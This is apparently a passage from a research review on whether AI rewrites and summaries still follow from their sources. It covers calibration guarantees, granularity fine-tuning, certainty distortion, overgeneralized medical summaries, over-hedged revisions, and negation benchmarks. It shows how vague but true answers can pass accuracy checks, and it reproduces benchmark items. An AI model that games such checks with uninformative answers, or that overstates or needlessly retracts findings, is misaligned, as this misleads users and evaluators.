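| Kadegaon is in the Kolhapur district | Kadegaon is in a district of Maharashtra, India | Yes, given that Kolhapur is in Maharashtra |
| Tim Whitnall was born on May 12, 1954 | There is no available information about his birthdate | No |
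| Yoon Seok-ho's films explore trauma | His films explore emotional experience and social commentary | No, since social commentary is new |
| Zia Fatehabadi used the "radif", a repeated phrase, in his poems | The "radif" is a traditional feature of classical Urdu poetry | No |

The rewrites of Imai's death and Kadegaon's location worked as intended. Imai, a Japanese film director, died in 1991, and Kadegaon is in the neighboring Sangli district, so both rewrites are true although the source claims are false. The rewrite about Urdu poetry is also true, but it doesn't mention Fatehabadi, so it would be true whether or not he wrote poetry.

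This trained model wasn't calibrated with Learn-Then-Test, so the guarantee doesn't cover these rewrites. But similar rewrites could pass the accuracy test that the guarantee depends on. Under the grading prompt, an answer counts as correct if it doesn't contradict the correct one, however general it is. If the correct answer is "Lion", "Something" counts as correct, and so does "Somebody wrote it" for the author of *The Great Gatsby*. Both follow from the correct answers but tell the reader almost nothing. The rewrite about Díaz's birthday doesn't follow from the date, but it doesn't contradict it either. The prompt has no separate grade for an answer that is true but irrelevant.

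Suppose a system answered every question about a birthday with "a day that is not a common birthdate", and this was true of 95 percent of people. Given enough calibration questions, Learn-Then-Test could correctly guarantee over 90 percent accuracy, although none of the answers would follow from the dates they replaced.

Accuracy tests could still provide some evidence about entailment if they tracked individual answers. When a correct answer entails its rewrite, the rewrite must be correct too, so a correct answer with an incorrect rewrite would prove that the rewrite didn't follow (assuming the grader made no mistakes). The published accuracy curves show only the net change. If rewriting raises the number of correct answers from 40 to 60 out of 100, it may have fixed 20 wrong answers and made no correct ones wrong, or it may have fixed 35 and made 15 correct ones wrong. Even if every correct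 answer stayed correct, the test couldn't rule out failures of entailment, because the system could be replacing its answers with unrelated truths.

### Scoring vaguer claims against the evidence

*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that controls specificity claim by claim in longer answers. The system splits a draft into claims, writes one coarser version of each, and estimates how well the available evidence supports both versions. It keeps the original claim if its score is high enough, uses the coarser version if only that one passes, and otherwise omits the claim.

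The main test used GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 prompts from LongFact, a benchmark for long factual answers. The answers contained 11,705 claims. The utility score gives 1 point for a supported original claim, 0.6 for a supported coarser claim and 0 for an omitted one, and subtracts 1 for any unsupported claim. The table shows the average score per original claim.

| Method | Claims in the output | Support precision | Utility |
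|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every claim | 11,705 | 0.923 | 0.846 |
| Withhold doubtful answers entirely | 7,365 | 0.983 | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 0.988 | 0.902 |
| Generalize or delete, preset thresholds | 10,948 | 0.993 | 0.852 |
| Generalize or delete, calibrated thresholds | 11,085 | 0.987 | 0.913 |
| Generalize or delete, perfect knowledge of support | 11,056 | 1.000 | 0.936 |

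Support precision is the share of the output's claims that the evidence supports. With calibrated thresholds, the system had higher utility than one that only deletes claims, and almost the same precision.

Generalization played a small part in this result. Huang and colleagues report that the calibrated system retained 93.81 percent of the original specificity, counting each coarser claim as 0.6 of a claim. The number of coarser claims must therefore have been about

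(11,085 − 0.9381 × 11,705) / 0.4 ≈ 261,

or roughly 2 percent of all claims. With the preset thresholds, the system generalized about 2,100 claims, and its utility was much lower because it made many supported claims needlessly vague.

The last row of the table shows the most that generalization could have achieved. About 900 of the original claims lacked support. Even if the system had identified every supported version correctly, it would have had to omit 649 of these claims because their coarser versions lacked support too. Some of the 649 may have been wrong at any level of detail, but the system wrote only one coarser version of each, and a still vaguer one might have had support.

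The calibration offers a weaker assurance than Learn-Then-Test. Huang and colleagues required a statistical upper bound on the share of unsupported claims to be below 10 percent. They say this isn't a full conformal guarantee, because they used the same data to choose the thresholds and check the bound. The limit was also loose for this dataset, since only 7.7 percent of the original claims lacked support. The system could probably have met it by keeping every original claim.

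None of these scores depends on whether the less specific version follows from the original claim. Suppose a draft states that an agreement was signed in Geneva in a certain year, and the evidence confirms only the place. "The agreement was signed in Geneva" would score 0.6 points. "Geneva has hosted many negotiations" would score the same if the evidence supported it, even though it doesn't mention the agreement.

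### Generalizing along a fixed hierarchy

A program can avoid this problem by generalizing according to fixed rules. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) does this for dates and places. It builds on a 2024 paper by Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva, which introduced GRANOLA-EQ, a dataset that gives each question several correct answers at different levels of detail. For "Who is the author of *The Golden Gate*?", these are "Alistair MacLean", "a Scottish novelist" and "a novelist". The 2024 paper also proposed response aggregation, in which a model answers a question several times, then gives the most specific answer consistent with all the samples. If the samples have nothing meaningful in common, the model declines to answer.

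*Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model wrote GRANOLA-EQ's answers and set the number of levels for each question, without fixed rules. England appears 487 times in the dataset, at different levels depending on the question. The answers may well be correct, but someone would have to check whether each follows from the one before.

Ellinger and Groh use a program to derive less specific versions of dates. From Albert Einstein's birthday, March 14, 1879, it derives March 1879, spring 1879, 1879, the 1870s and the nineteenth century. Most of these follow from the calendar alone, but "spring 1879" also requires assuming that spring starts on March 1 and that the person was in the northern hemisphere. In a small check of 25 answers, the program read every date correctly.

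Generalizing a place name requires outside information. A small language model finds the place names in an answer, and the system looks up each one's region, country and continent in Wikidata. If an answer names both Munich and North Rhine-Westphalia, which are in different parts of Germany, the system keeps only Germany and Europe. A fixed hierarchy of places can give wrong results where borders have moved, as with Immanuel Kant's birthplace.

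The rules are safe here because every question asks when or where somebody was born or died, and the answers are affirmative. If the answers were negated, the same rules would make the claims stronger.

### How much accuracy a fixed cap adds

Ellinger and Groh tested four models on the birth and death dates of well-known people. Keeping only the year from each answer raised the accuracy of one model, Ministral 3 3B, from 38.4 to 74.5 percent. Each year follows from the date the model gave, so the gain doesn't come from replacing answers with unrelated truths.

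But not all of it comes from removing false details. The test counts an answer as wrong if it is more precise than the reference, which may give only a year for a historical figure. The cap then removes a detail that nobody could verify and that may have been right. Ellinger and Groh also chose the cap after seeing the test results, so it is a demanding comparison for other methods but not a fair estimate of how a cap would do on new questions.

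Accuracy alone would favor the vaguest answers, so they also use a utility score. A wrong answer scores −1, a refusal 0 and a correct date

log(1000 / length in years) / log(1000 × 365),

where the length is that of the period the answer covers. An exact date scores 1, a year about 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. Suppose a model gives Amelia Earhart's exact birth date a probability of 0.4, the year 0.7 and the decade 0.9. Its expected scores would be −0.20 for the date, 0.08 for the year and 0.22 for the decade, so the decade would be the best of the three.

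The table gives the results for dates, with utility multiplied by 100. "Capped" means limited to the century for LFM2.5-1.2B and to the year for the other models.

| Model | Accuracy: original | Capped | Fine-tuned | Utility: original | Capped | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 13.8% | 87.1% | 56.0% | −73.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38.4% | 74.5% | 69.5% | −23.8 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
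| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.0% | 84.0% | 70.1% | 20.0 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 62.6% | −2.6 | 29.9 | 15.5 |

LFM had the highest capped accuracy of the four models but the lowest capped utility, because it got little right beyond the century.

### Training a model to choose its level of detail

The fine-tuned models learned to choose a level of detail for each question. To create the training data, Ellinger and Groh asked each model every question 20 times. The target answer was the most specific date or place that at least 16 of the 20 answers agreed on. If the answers didn't agree on anything, the target was "I don't know".

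Fine-tuning improved both accuracy and utility on dates for all four models. It also gave higher utility than the cap for the three smaller models, though only barely for LFM. Results for places were mixed. Fine-tuning lowered Ministral's accuracy from 44.1 to 31.9 percent but raised its utility from −12.0 to 4.8. Since a correct answer earns at most 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, the fine-tuned model must have given no answer to at least 41 percent of the questions. Response aggregation did better than fine-tuning on places for every model except LFM, but it needs 20 samples for each new question.

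The training targets reflect agreement among the model's samples, which can agree on a wrong answer. Gemma originally answered that the chemist Harold Urey was born on January 29, 1898, and all 20 samples gave that year. After training, it answered "1898". This follows from the original answer, but both are false because Urey was born in 1893.

The opposite happened with a question about the wife of the actor Paul Gross. Qwen answered Katharine Ross before training and "a Canadian actress and producer" after it. Gross is married to Martha Burns, a Canadian actress, and Ellinger and Groh list this as a successful generalization. But Ross is American, so the new answer doesn't follow from the old one. It may still be the better reply, because the fine-tuned model was answering the question afresh and not rewriting someone else's claim.

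Accuracy rose by 11 to 33 percentage points on kinds of GRANOLA-EQ questions left out of the training. Ellinger and Groh also compared answers using a rule that ranks correct answers above refusals, refusals above wrong answers, and more specific correct answers above less specific ones. A generic reply such as "an author" still won more often than it lost against every model, before and after training, because the models were wrong so often.

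### Human and automatic judgments of specificity

Two people independently compared 200 pairs of original and fine-tuned answers to check whether fine-tuning had made the answers less specific. They agreed on 68 percent of the pairs and settled the rest by discussion. The fine-tuned answer was less specific in 65 pairs, equally specific in 80 and more specific in 17. In another 17 pairs at least one answer was a refusal, and the remaining 21 couldn't be compared. Ellinger and Groh told the annotators to ignore whether the answers were correct, so an answer labeled less specific could still contradict the original, as "born in the 1870s" contradicts "born on March 14, 1889".

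Granuscore automates such comparisons. It places words and phrases in a mathematical space, with general terms near the center and specific ones farther out, and converts their positions into a score from 0 to 100. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, and "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 82. Ellinger and colleagues found that it correctly ordered 89 percent of pairs of answers to the same question in GRANOLA-EQ, but they had also trained it on other questions from that dataset. It did worse on the hand-labeled pairs, where Ellinger and Groh found that counting words agreed better with the human labels and combining the two measures worked best.

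A broader term makes a negative claim stronger, so even a perfect measure of specificity couldn't replace a check for entailment. Granuscore drops common function words before scoring a sentence, so the word "not" probably doesn't affect the score.

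## Comparisons of source texts with their rewrites

A rewrite can be true and still misstate its source, so some researchers compare the two texts. Belem and colleagues measured whether rewrites sound more or less certain than their sources. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured whether summaries apply a study's findings too broadly. Both studies recorded changes that usually mean the source no longer entails the rewrite, though neither tested for entailment.

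### Measuring a change in certainty

Let c(x) be how certain a text x sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. The change in certainty is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source).

Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. Changing "X may cause Y" to "X causes Y" makes δ positive, and the reverse change makes it negative.

Scoring each text separately worked badly. One existing classifier gave a certainty score of 0.997 to a finding that "suggested" something, so a version that "strongly" supported it could hardly score higher. Belem and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts side by side, without knowing which was the source. It chose one of five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", and judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two judgments pointed in opposite directions, the researchers counted the pair as unchanged.

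The judge was validated on 240 pairs, using answers from 129 people who each compared 20 pairs. Although people often disagreed with one another, the judge's answers had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human answer, compared with 0.34 for a typical person. The judge is therefore a reasonable measure of how certain a text sounds to readers, which differs from what the text entails.

The science data consisted of 397 one-sentence research findings. Models either paraphrased them or rewrote them as a *New York Times* journalist would. The medical data consisted of 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, which models either paraphrased or simplified for patients. Half of the X-ray sentences were chosen because they sounded uncertain, so the results don't show how often rewriting changes the certainty of ordinary reports. The table shows the percentage of rewrites that sounded more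 or less certain than the source.

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-rays, paraphrased | X-rays, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

The peak of 75.3 percent includes many slight changes. When Belem and colleagues counted only pairs in which one text was "clearly" more certain, the rates for news rewriting fell to between 4.3 and 15.6 percent.

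They also applied the judge to news sentences that journalists had written about the same findings, and 23.9 percent differed in certainty from the source. This suggests that the models changed certainty more often than journalists do, but the comparison is uncontrolled because the journalists had other information and their own editorial aims, and nobody had asked them to rewrite a single sentence. The dataset also included only news sentences that closely matched a finding, which may have excluded the most heavily altered ones.

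Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. On the science tasks, three of the five raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while GPT-5.4 nano and Llama did both about equally often. On the X-ray tasks, only Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it. The models were most likely to raise certainty when the source was hedged. Among the least certain quarter of the science findings, every model except GPT-5.4 nano made at least half sound more certain.

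### Why the upward rate matters most

A rewrite that removes certainty often follows from its source, but one that adds certainty usually doesn't, because "X may cause Y" doesn't entail "X causes Y". In one example, the source reports that 242 patients on one drug and 95 on another stopped treatment because of bleeding, and the rewrite reports only that "significantly more" stopped on the first drug. The judge considered the rewrite slightly less certain. It follows from the source but omits the number of patients affected.

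The relevant figure for checking whether rewrites preserve truth is therefore the share that became more certain. It can lead to a different conclusion than the total does, as it does for larger models. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | News: more certain | News: any change | X-ray paraphrase: more certain | X-ray paraphrase: any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 | 44.3 | 20.8 | 25.8 |
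| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1 | 39.5 | 9.8 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 46.1 | 16.2 | 19.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 74.8 | 19.9 | 29.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 66.8 | 11.4 | 27.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 55.7 | 17.4 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 75.3 | 14.8 | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 69.5 | 15.5 | 18.6 |

On the news task, GPT-5.4 changed certainty slightly more often than GPT-5.4 nano but raised it much less often, so it probably produced fewer rewrites that don't follow from the original claim. The two Gemini models show the opposite pattern, since the total rate of changes fell while the rate of increases rose slightly.

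The upward rate measures how confident a text sounds, so even this rate does not directly count entailment failures. A rewrite can sound more confident and still follow from the source. "Most, and perhaps all, of the patients recovered" entails "Most of the patients recovered", which sounds firmer because the hedge is gone. In a real example, an X-ray report stated that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude", and the rewrite stated that it was difficult to determine whether there was any. The two statements mean nearly the same thing, but the judge rated the rewrite as clearly more certain.

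A rewrite can also fail to follow from its source without sounding more certain. One study found that only teenagers whose school started at 8:30 or later spent enough time in bed, on average, to allow eight hours of sleep. According to the rewrite, only those teenagers "typically get enough rest". The judge saw no difference in certainty, but the rewrite doesn't follow, because teenagers can spend enough time in bed and still sleep too little.

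The judge also makes mistakes. Under an earlier version of its instructions, it labeled 9 of 100 pairs as increases in certainty when the two texts were meant to be equally certain. If it errs at a similar rate under the final version, the lowest upward rates in the table could be mostly noise. The true rate of entailment failure could therefore be higher or lower than the upward rate.

Belem and colleagues also tested whole abstracts and found that models raised the certainty of 11 to 23 percent of the claims, at least three times as often as they lowered it. Nobody has validated the judge against human readers for texts of that length.

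### Repeated paraphrasing and instructions to preserve certainty

An error at one step in a chain of paraphrases or generalizations can make the later steps wrong too, and later paraphrases rarely restore a missing hedge. One chain began with "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs). One later version used "may be present", and another used "are present".

When models paraphrased their own output five times, most of the change in the science findings came in the first round. But for the X-ray sentences, the share that sounded more certain than the source kept rising, from 20 to 40 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. The share that sounded less certain stayed nearly flat.

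The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedging words as the science findings, probably in part because they were selected for their uncertainty. There were therefore more hedges to lose, which may explain the difference.

Belem and colleagues found that instructions reduced distortion but did not eliminate it. They added three to the science tasks, one at a time, telling the models to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, total distortion fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent for paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 percent for news. The share of paraphrases that became more certain fell from 26.7 percent to 25.8 percent with the first instruction, 24.6 percent with the first two, and 19.4 percent with all three.

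Most of that improvement came with the explicit instruction about certainty, which also made increases and decreases about equally common. Individual rewrites were still not safe despite this balance, since nearly one in five sounded more certain than its source.

### From one trial to a general claim

A summary can overstate a study by applying its result to more people than the study did, even without sounding more certain. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three signs of this in the conclusions of 4,900 summaries by ten models. The signs were a generic sentence (one about a whole category, without a word like "most"), a change from past to present tense, and a recommendation where the source only described a result.

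The sources were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. Two researchers labeled each text's conclusion as broad or restricted. A third, who didn't know which texts came from models, labeled 100 of the texts with similar results.

The medical abstracts give the clearest comparison because only 20 of the 100 already had a broad conclusion. Of the 100 science abstracts, 88 had one, which left models little room to overgeneralize. The table shows how many of 100 summaries of medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion that the source lacked. Peters and Chin-Yee did not test every model with the second prompt.

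| Model | Asked for a summary | Also told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |

At most 5 of the 100 summaries changed a broad conclusion into a restricted one. The instruction not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across all the abstract summaries, though it seems to have helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

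A summary by LLaMA 3.3 turned a detailed result into a generic claim. The source reported a 26-week trial of the drug dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The table splits the change into steps and simplifies the wording.

| Claim | Change | Does it follow from the claim above? |
|---|---|---|
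| In the trial, 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide a week controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks | | |
| In the trial, dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo | Dose and duration deleted | Yes |
| In the trial, dulaglutide was effective | Comparison replaced | Yes, if "effective" means better than a placebo |
| Dulaglutide is effective in young people with type 2 diabetes | Past result replaced with a present-tense generic | No |
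| Dulaglutide is effective and safe in young people with type 2 diabetes | Safety added | No |

Omitting the dose and duration is harmless when the claim is about the trial, but it broadens a generic claim, because readers may apply that claim to other doses or to years of treatment. The safety claim is new, since the original conclusion covered only blood sugar and body mass index. The rewritten claims may all be true, but the source sentence doesn't contain enough evidence to establish them.

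The short summaries that experts write for *NEJM Journal Watch* did not draw significantly broader conclusions than the medical articles they covered. When GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarized the same articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high as in the experts' summaries. The experts were writing for other doctors, so press officers or reporters might not have done as well.

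An odds ratio can make a difference look larger than a comparison of percentages does. Broad conclusions appeared in 89 of 100 LLaMA 3.3 summaries and 20 of 100 abstracts. They were about 4.5 times as common in the summaries, but the odds were about 32 times as high (89/11 divided by 20/80).

A summary's broad conclusion may still follow from the source text. In one flagged summary, a trial "suggests" that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin at preventing blood clots after joint surgery. Patients given aspirin in the trial did have more clots, so the hedged sentence arguably follows. The method also can't detect a new overgeneralization in a summary if its source was already labeled broad.

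Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. Someone who reads about a diabetes trial probably wants to know whether the drug works in general, and Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some broad conclusions are justified. But a reader who sees only the summary can't tell whether the researchers or the model made the generalization.

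In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people to rate 18 research conclusions in different wordings. On average, people judged that a generic applied to more of the population than the same finding in the past tense. Compared with laypeople, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated generics as broader and more credible, while psychologists and biomedical researchers rated them as less broad and less credible.

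In the same study, people and models also chose how best to report a statistically significant finding about a treatment. ChatGPT-5 chose "XYZ is an effective treatment" in 52 percent of its answers, compared with 6 percent for people. DeepSeek, like most people, preferred "This study suggests". But an earlier version of DeepSeek had overgeneralized in many of its summaries, so a model's stated preference may not reliably predict how it writes.

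### Newer models that weaken claims

The newest models can err in the other direction. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and asked for revisions that would hold up under peer review. Another model then compared each original claim with its revision. It counted a claim as softened if the revision made it more tentative or limited it to the tested settings, and as retracted if the revision said that it did not hold or had not been shown. It also counted qualifications that had no basis in the original paragraph.

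| Model | Claims softened | Claims retracted | Unsupported qualifications per 100 words | The same, when asked only to polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0.2% | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28% | 0.6% | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 7.9% | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | 0.4% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 0.2% | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.7 | 17% | 1.0% | 0.23 | 0.04 |

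Softened claims often follow from the originals. "Our method performs better on these benchmarks" follows from "Our method performs better" if the original covers those benchmarks. Retractions don't follow from the original claim, although they sound more cautious. One paper found that the plain-language summaries in the journal *eLife* simplify their articles more than another source's summaries do. GPT-6 Astra replaced this with "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification", which doesn't follow from the original claim. The paper's readability scores supported the original.

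Many retractions improved the papers. Two PhD students compared 58 claims from GPT-6 Astra's revisions with the full papers. They agreed that 28 changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. No change that both students called a retraction affected a claim that both considered supported. In a summary, though, the same changes would misreport the papers' conclusions.

The exact retraction rates are uncertain because the automated tracker labeled 46 of the 58 changes as retractions and the students agreed on only 18. Liao and colleagues focused on weakened claims, so their results don't show whether the newest models still strengthen claims.

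The effect of asking for accuracy seems to depend on the task and the model. In the earlier study, asking for it led to broader summaries. But when Liao and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to make a paragraph "scientifically accurate", without mentioning reviewers, it retracted 6.6 percent of the claims, about as many as when they mentioned peer review.

Evidence from everyday writing is also mixed. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words in abstracts from machine-learning conferences fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, or 22.8 percent, after language models came into use. This is consistent with models removing hedges, but the field's topics and habits also changed over the same period. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an essay-writing experiment, heavy use of a model raised the number of essays that took no side by nearly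 70 percent. It also reports that models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when asked to correct only the grammar.

### Proposed causes

Journalistic style explains part of the increase in certainty. Asking for a news sentence raised total distortion by 27 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 15 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Both models tended to replace phrases such as "These studies provide evidence that" with "Scientists have discovered that". GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the researchers' phrasing, and its total distortion rose by only 7 points. But style doesn't explain all of the increase, because models also added certainty when they paraphrased X-ray reports.

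Shortening a text can also remove hedges. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain than their sources. But for several models, about half of the news rewrites within one word of the source's length also sounded more certain, so shortening is only part of the explanation.

A third possible explanation is preference training, in which developers adjust a model toward answers that people or other models rate highly. If raters prefer confident answers, the model may learn to drop hedges. The evidence is indirect. Earlier research on question answering found that models tended to use confident wording after such training, but neither Belem and colleagues nor Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' rewrites before and after the training.

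Peters and Chin-Yee point out that ChatGPT-4.5, then a preview version, overgeneralized less than most of the other new models. This is weak support because it comes from one model, and the Claude models, which were finished products, did at least as well. The results for GPT-6 Astra also show that a recent model can tend toward caution.

Preference training could encourage caution, depending on who rates the text. When Liao and colleagues used two models as reviewers, removing only the unsupported qualifications from a revision lowered its overall score by 0.82 points out of 10. They did not test whether such scores had shaped any model's training.

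Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the accuracy instruction may have backfired in the way that telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. In the other study, certainty distortion did not rise when the instruction "Do not hallucinate", also phrased as a prohibition, was added.

Randomness in word choice doesn't explain the changes, though its effect is unclear. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 percent lower when they set the models to always choose the most likely next word. Belem and colleagues found that the same setting increased certainty distortion. The two studies used different models and measured different changes, so both results may be right.

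Another possible cause is prior belief, since a model that already accepts a claim might state it more firmly than the source does. Belem and colleagues asked the models how strongly they supported or opposed each science finding, then compared the answers with the changes in certainty. The correlation was about −0.1, so stated beliefs explained almost none of the changes.

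## Controlled tests of models on negation, quantifiers and probability words

A real summary usually changes several things at once, so comparing it with its source seldom shows which construction caused an error. A controlled test changes one thing at a time. Suppose a model labels "Ada owns a dog" as following from "Ada owns a poodle". It may be using the whole sentence, or it may be using a shortcut that approves any rewrite with a broader word. Changing "owns" to "doesn't own" in both sentences distinguishes these explanations, because the second sentence no longer follows from the first but the shortcut would still approve it.

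The table shows five test items, two with simplified wording. The first three come from the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED), which Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* The fourth is from the diagnostic part of GLUE, a 2018 collection of language tests, and appears in a survey by AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025). The last is from Hasan and colleagues.

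| Source claim | Rewrite | Does it follow? | Answer from a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is on the chair | A cat is sleeping on the chair | No | No, because the rewrite is more specific |
| Tom hardly ever listens to music | Tom hardly ever listens to rock 'n' roll | Yes | No, because "rock 'n' roll" is narrower |
| Exactly one man ran quickly | Exactly one man ran | No | Yes, because "ran" is broader |
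| Someone has principles to live by | Everyone has principles to live by | No | Yes, because nearly all the words match |
| Savir might be at the party | It is probable that Savir will be at the party | No | Yes, because nearly all the words match |

The broader-word shortcut works well on most training data. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that general words are more common than specific ones, and that most pairs in NLI datasets go from a specific claim to a more general one. Models trained on these pairs learned to treat common words in the second sentence as a sign of entailment, and they did worse on pairs that went the other way. Yanaka and colleagues found only 77 downward inferences among the nearly 400,000 training pairs in MNLI, a standard dataset, so a model could ignore negation there with almost no loss of accuracy.

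### MED and downward inferences

Crowd workers helped to create about three quarters of MED. They saw a sentence with one part underlined and made that part more specific. Monotonicity rules determined the correct answer for each pair of original and edited sentences, and three workers also judged the pair. Yanaka and colleagues kept a pair only if all three judgments matched the rules, which left 3,354 of 15,339. This filter made the answers more reliable but removed many of the harder cases. The researchers then added reversed versions of many pairs, along with examples from linguistics publications and older test sets. The final dataset has 1,820 upward pairs, 3,270 downward pairs and 292 non-monotone pairs.

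Google's 2018 language model BERT did badly on the downward pairs after training on MNLI. Yanaka and colleagues also trained a version on HELP, a set of 36,000 computer-generated pairs, most of them downward. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column covers 240 upward pairs in which two reversals cancel out.

| Training data | Upward | Downward | Non-monotone | Two reversals |
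|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 82.7 | 22.8 | 52.7 | 74.2 |
| MNLI and HELP | 76.0 | 70.3 | 59.9 | 28.7 |

BERT scored 22.8 percent on the downward pairs, where guessing would get about half right, so it must have learned a pattern that gives the wrong answer in these sentences. A test on ordinary text could easily fail to reveal this problem. If 95 of every 100 rewrites involved upward contexts, this version of BERT would still score about 80 percent overall.

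The extra training fixed most of the downward errors but created new ones. "None of the sopranos sang with fewer than three of the tenors" entails "None of the sopranos sang with fewer than three of the male singers", because "none" and "fewer than" cancel out. BERT got most such pairs right before the extra training but most wrong afterwards. It seems to have learned that a negative word reverses the answer, but not that a second one reverses it again.

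BERT also failed to distinguish "few", which reverses the direction of entailment, from "a few", which doesn't. Yanaka and colleagues replaced "few" with "a few", or deleted it, in 148 downward pairs that every model had got wrong, and BERT's answers stayed the same.

"Every man sang" entails "Every man sang or danced", but BERT correctly classified only 4.2 percent of the upward pairs with an added "or". It may have treated longer sentences as more specific. A checker that made this mistake would wrongly conclude that the hedge "She was born in 1897 or 1898" doesn't follow from "She was born in 1897".

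A program with hand-written rules can make mistakes too. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) describes one that labels a changed word's context as upward, downward or non-monotone. The program's labels matched MED's on 88 percent of the pairs, even after two rounds of revisions based on MED. One remaining problem was that the word "only" led the program to label some upward contexts as non-monotone.

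### Nested negation in ScoNe

A negative word affects an inference only if the changed term is in its scope. *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) tests this with 1,202 sets of six sentence pairs. In the set below, shown in slightly simplified wording, each rewrite changes only "horse" to "racehorse". Other sets replace a narrower word with a broader one, which reverses all six answers.

The last three columns give the percentage of correct answers across all the sets. DeBERTa is a Microsoft model, here trained on three general NLI datasets. MoNLI is a dataset of similar pairs with at most one relevant negation. InstructGPT is an OpenAI model from 2022, and its results here are from its best prompt.

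| Source claim | Does the rewrite follow? | DeBERTa | DeBERTa with MoNLI | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cowboy fell off a horse | No | 82 | 96 | 99 |
| The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse | No | 86 | 88 | 97 |
| The cowboy, who was not old, was not proud that he fell off a horse | No | 82 | 100 | 98 |
| There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse | No | 91 | 9 | 89 |
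| The cowboy did not fall off a horse | Yes | 5 | 100 | 69 |
| The cowboy did not fall off a horse, but the event was not important | Yes | 5 | 100 | 43 |

A program that ignored every negation would get the first four rows right and the last two wrong, for an overall score of 67 percent. DeBERTa's results look much like this. InstructGPT scored 82 percent overall, but it also did much worse on the last two rows than on the first four.

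After training on MoNLI, DeBERTa could handle one relevant negation but failed when two were relevant. When She and colleagues added examples from ScoNe, DeBERTa scored 100 percent on all six types, even though the test used different nouns from the training examples. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) reports the same score for RoBERTa-large, a model similar to BERT. Both models can therefore learn the pattern and apply it to new words. We can't tell from these results how they would handle a construction that was missing from their training.

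InstructGPT handled negation much better when finishing a story, a familiar kind of text, than when answering questions about entailment, where it often failed to use the negation. In one story opening, Glen either is or is not a fan of learning math, and then finds out that his new school requires a calculus course. The test used 74 sets of three such openings, and InstructGPT's continuations made sense in 92 to 95 percent of cases.

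### Small open models on "not"

The newer studies below use their own test items instead of MED and ScoNe, so they give only indirect evidence of whether recent models still rely on the broader-word shortcut.

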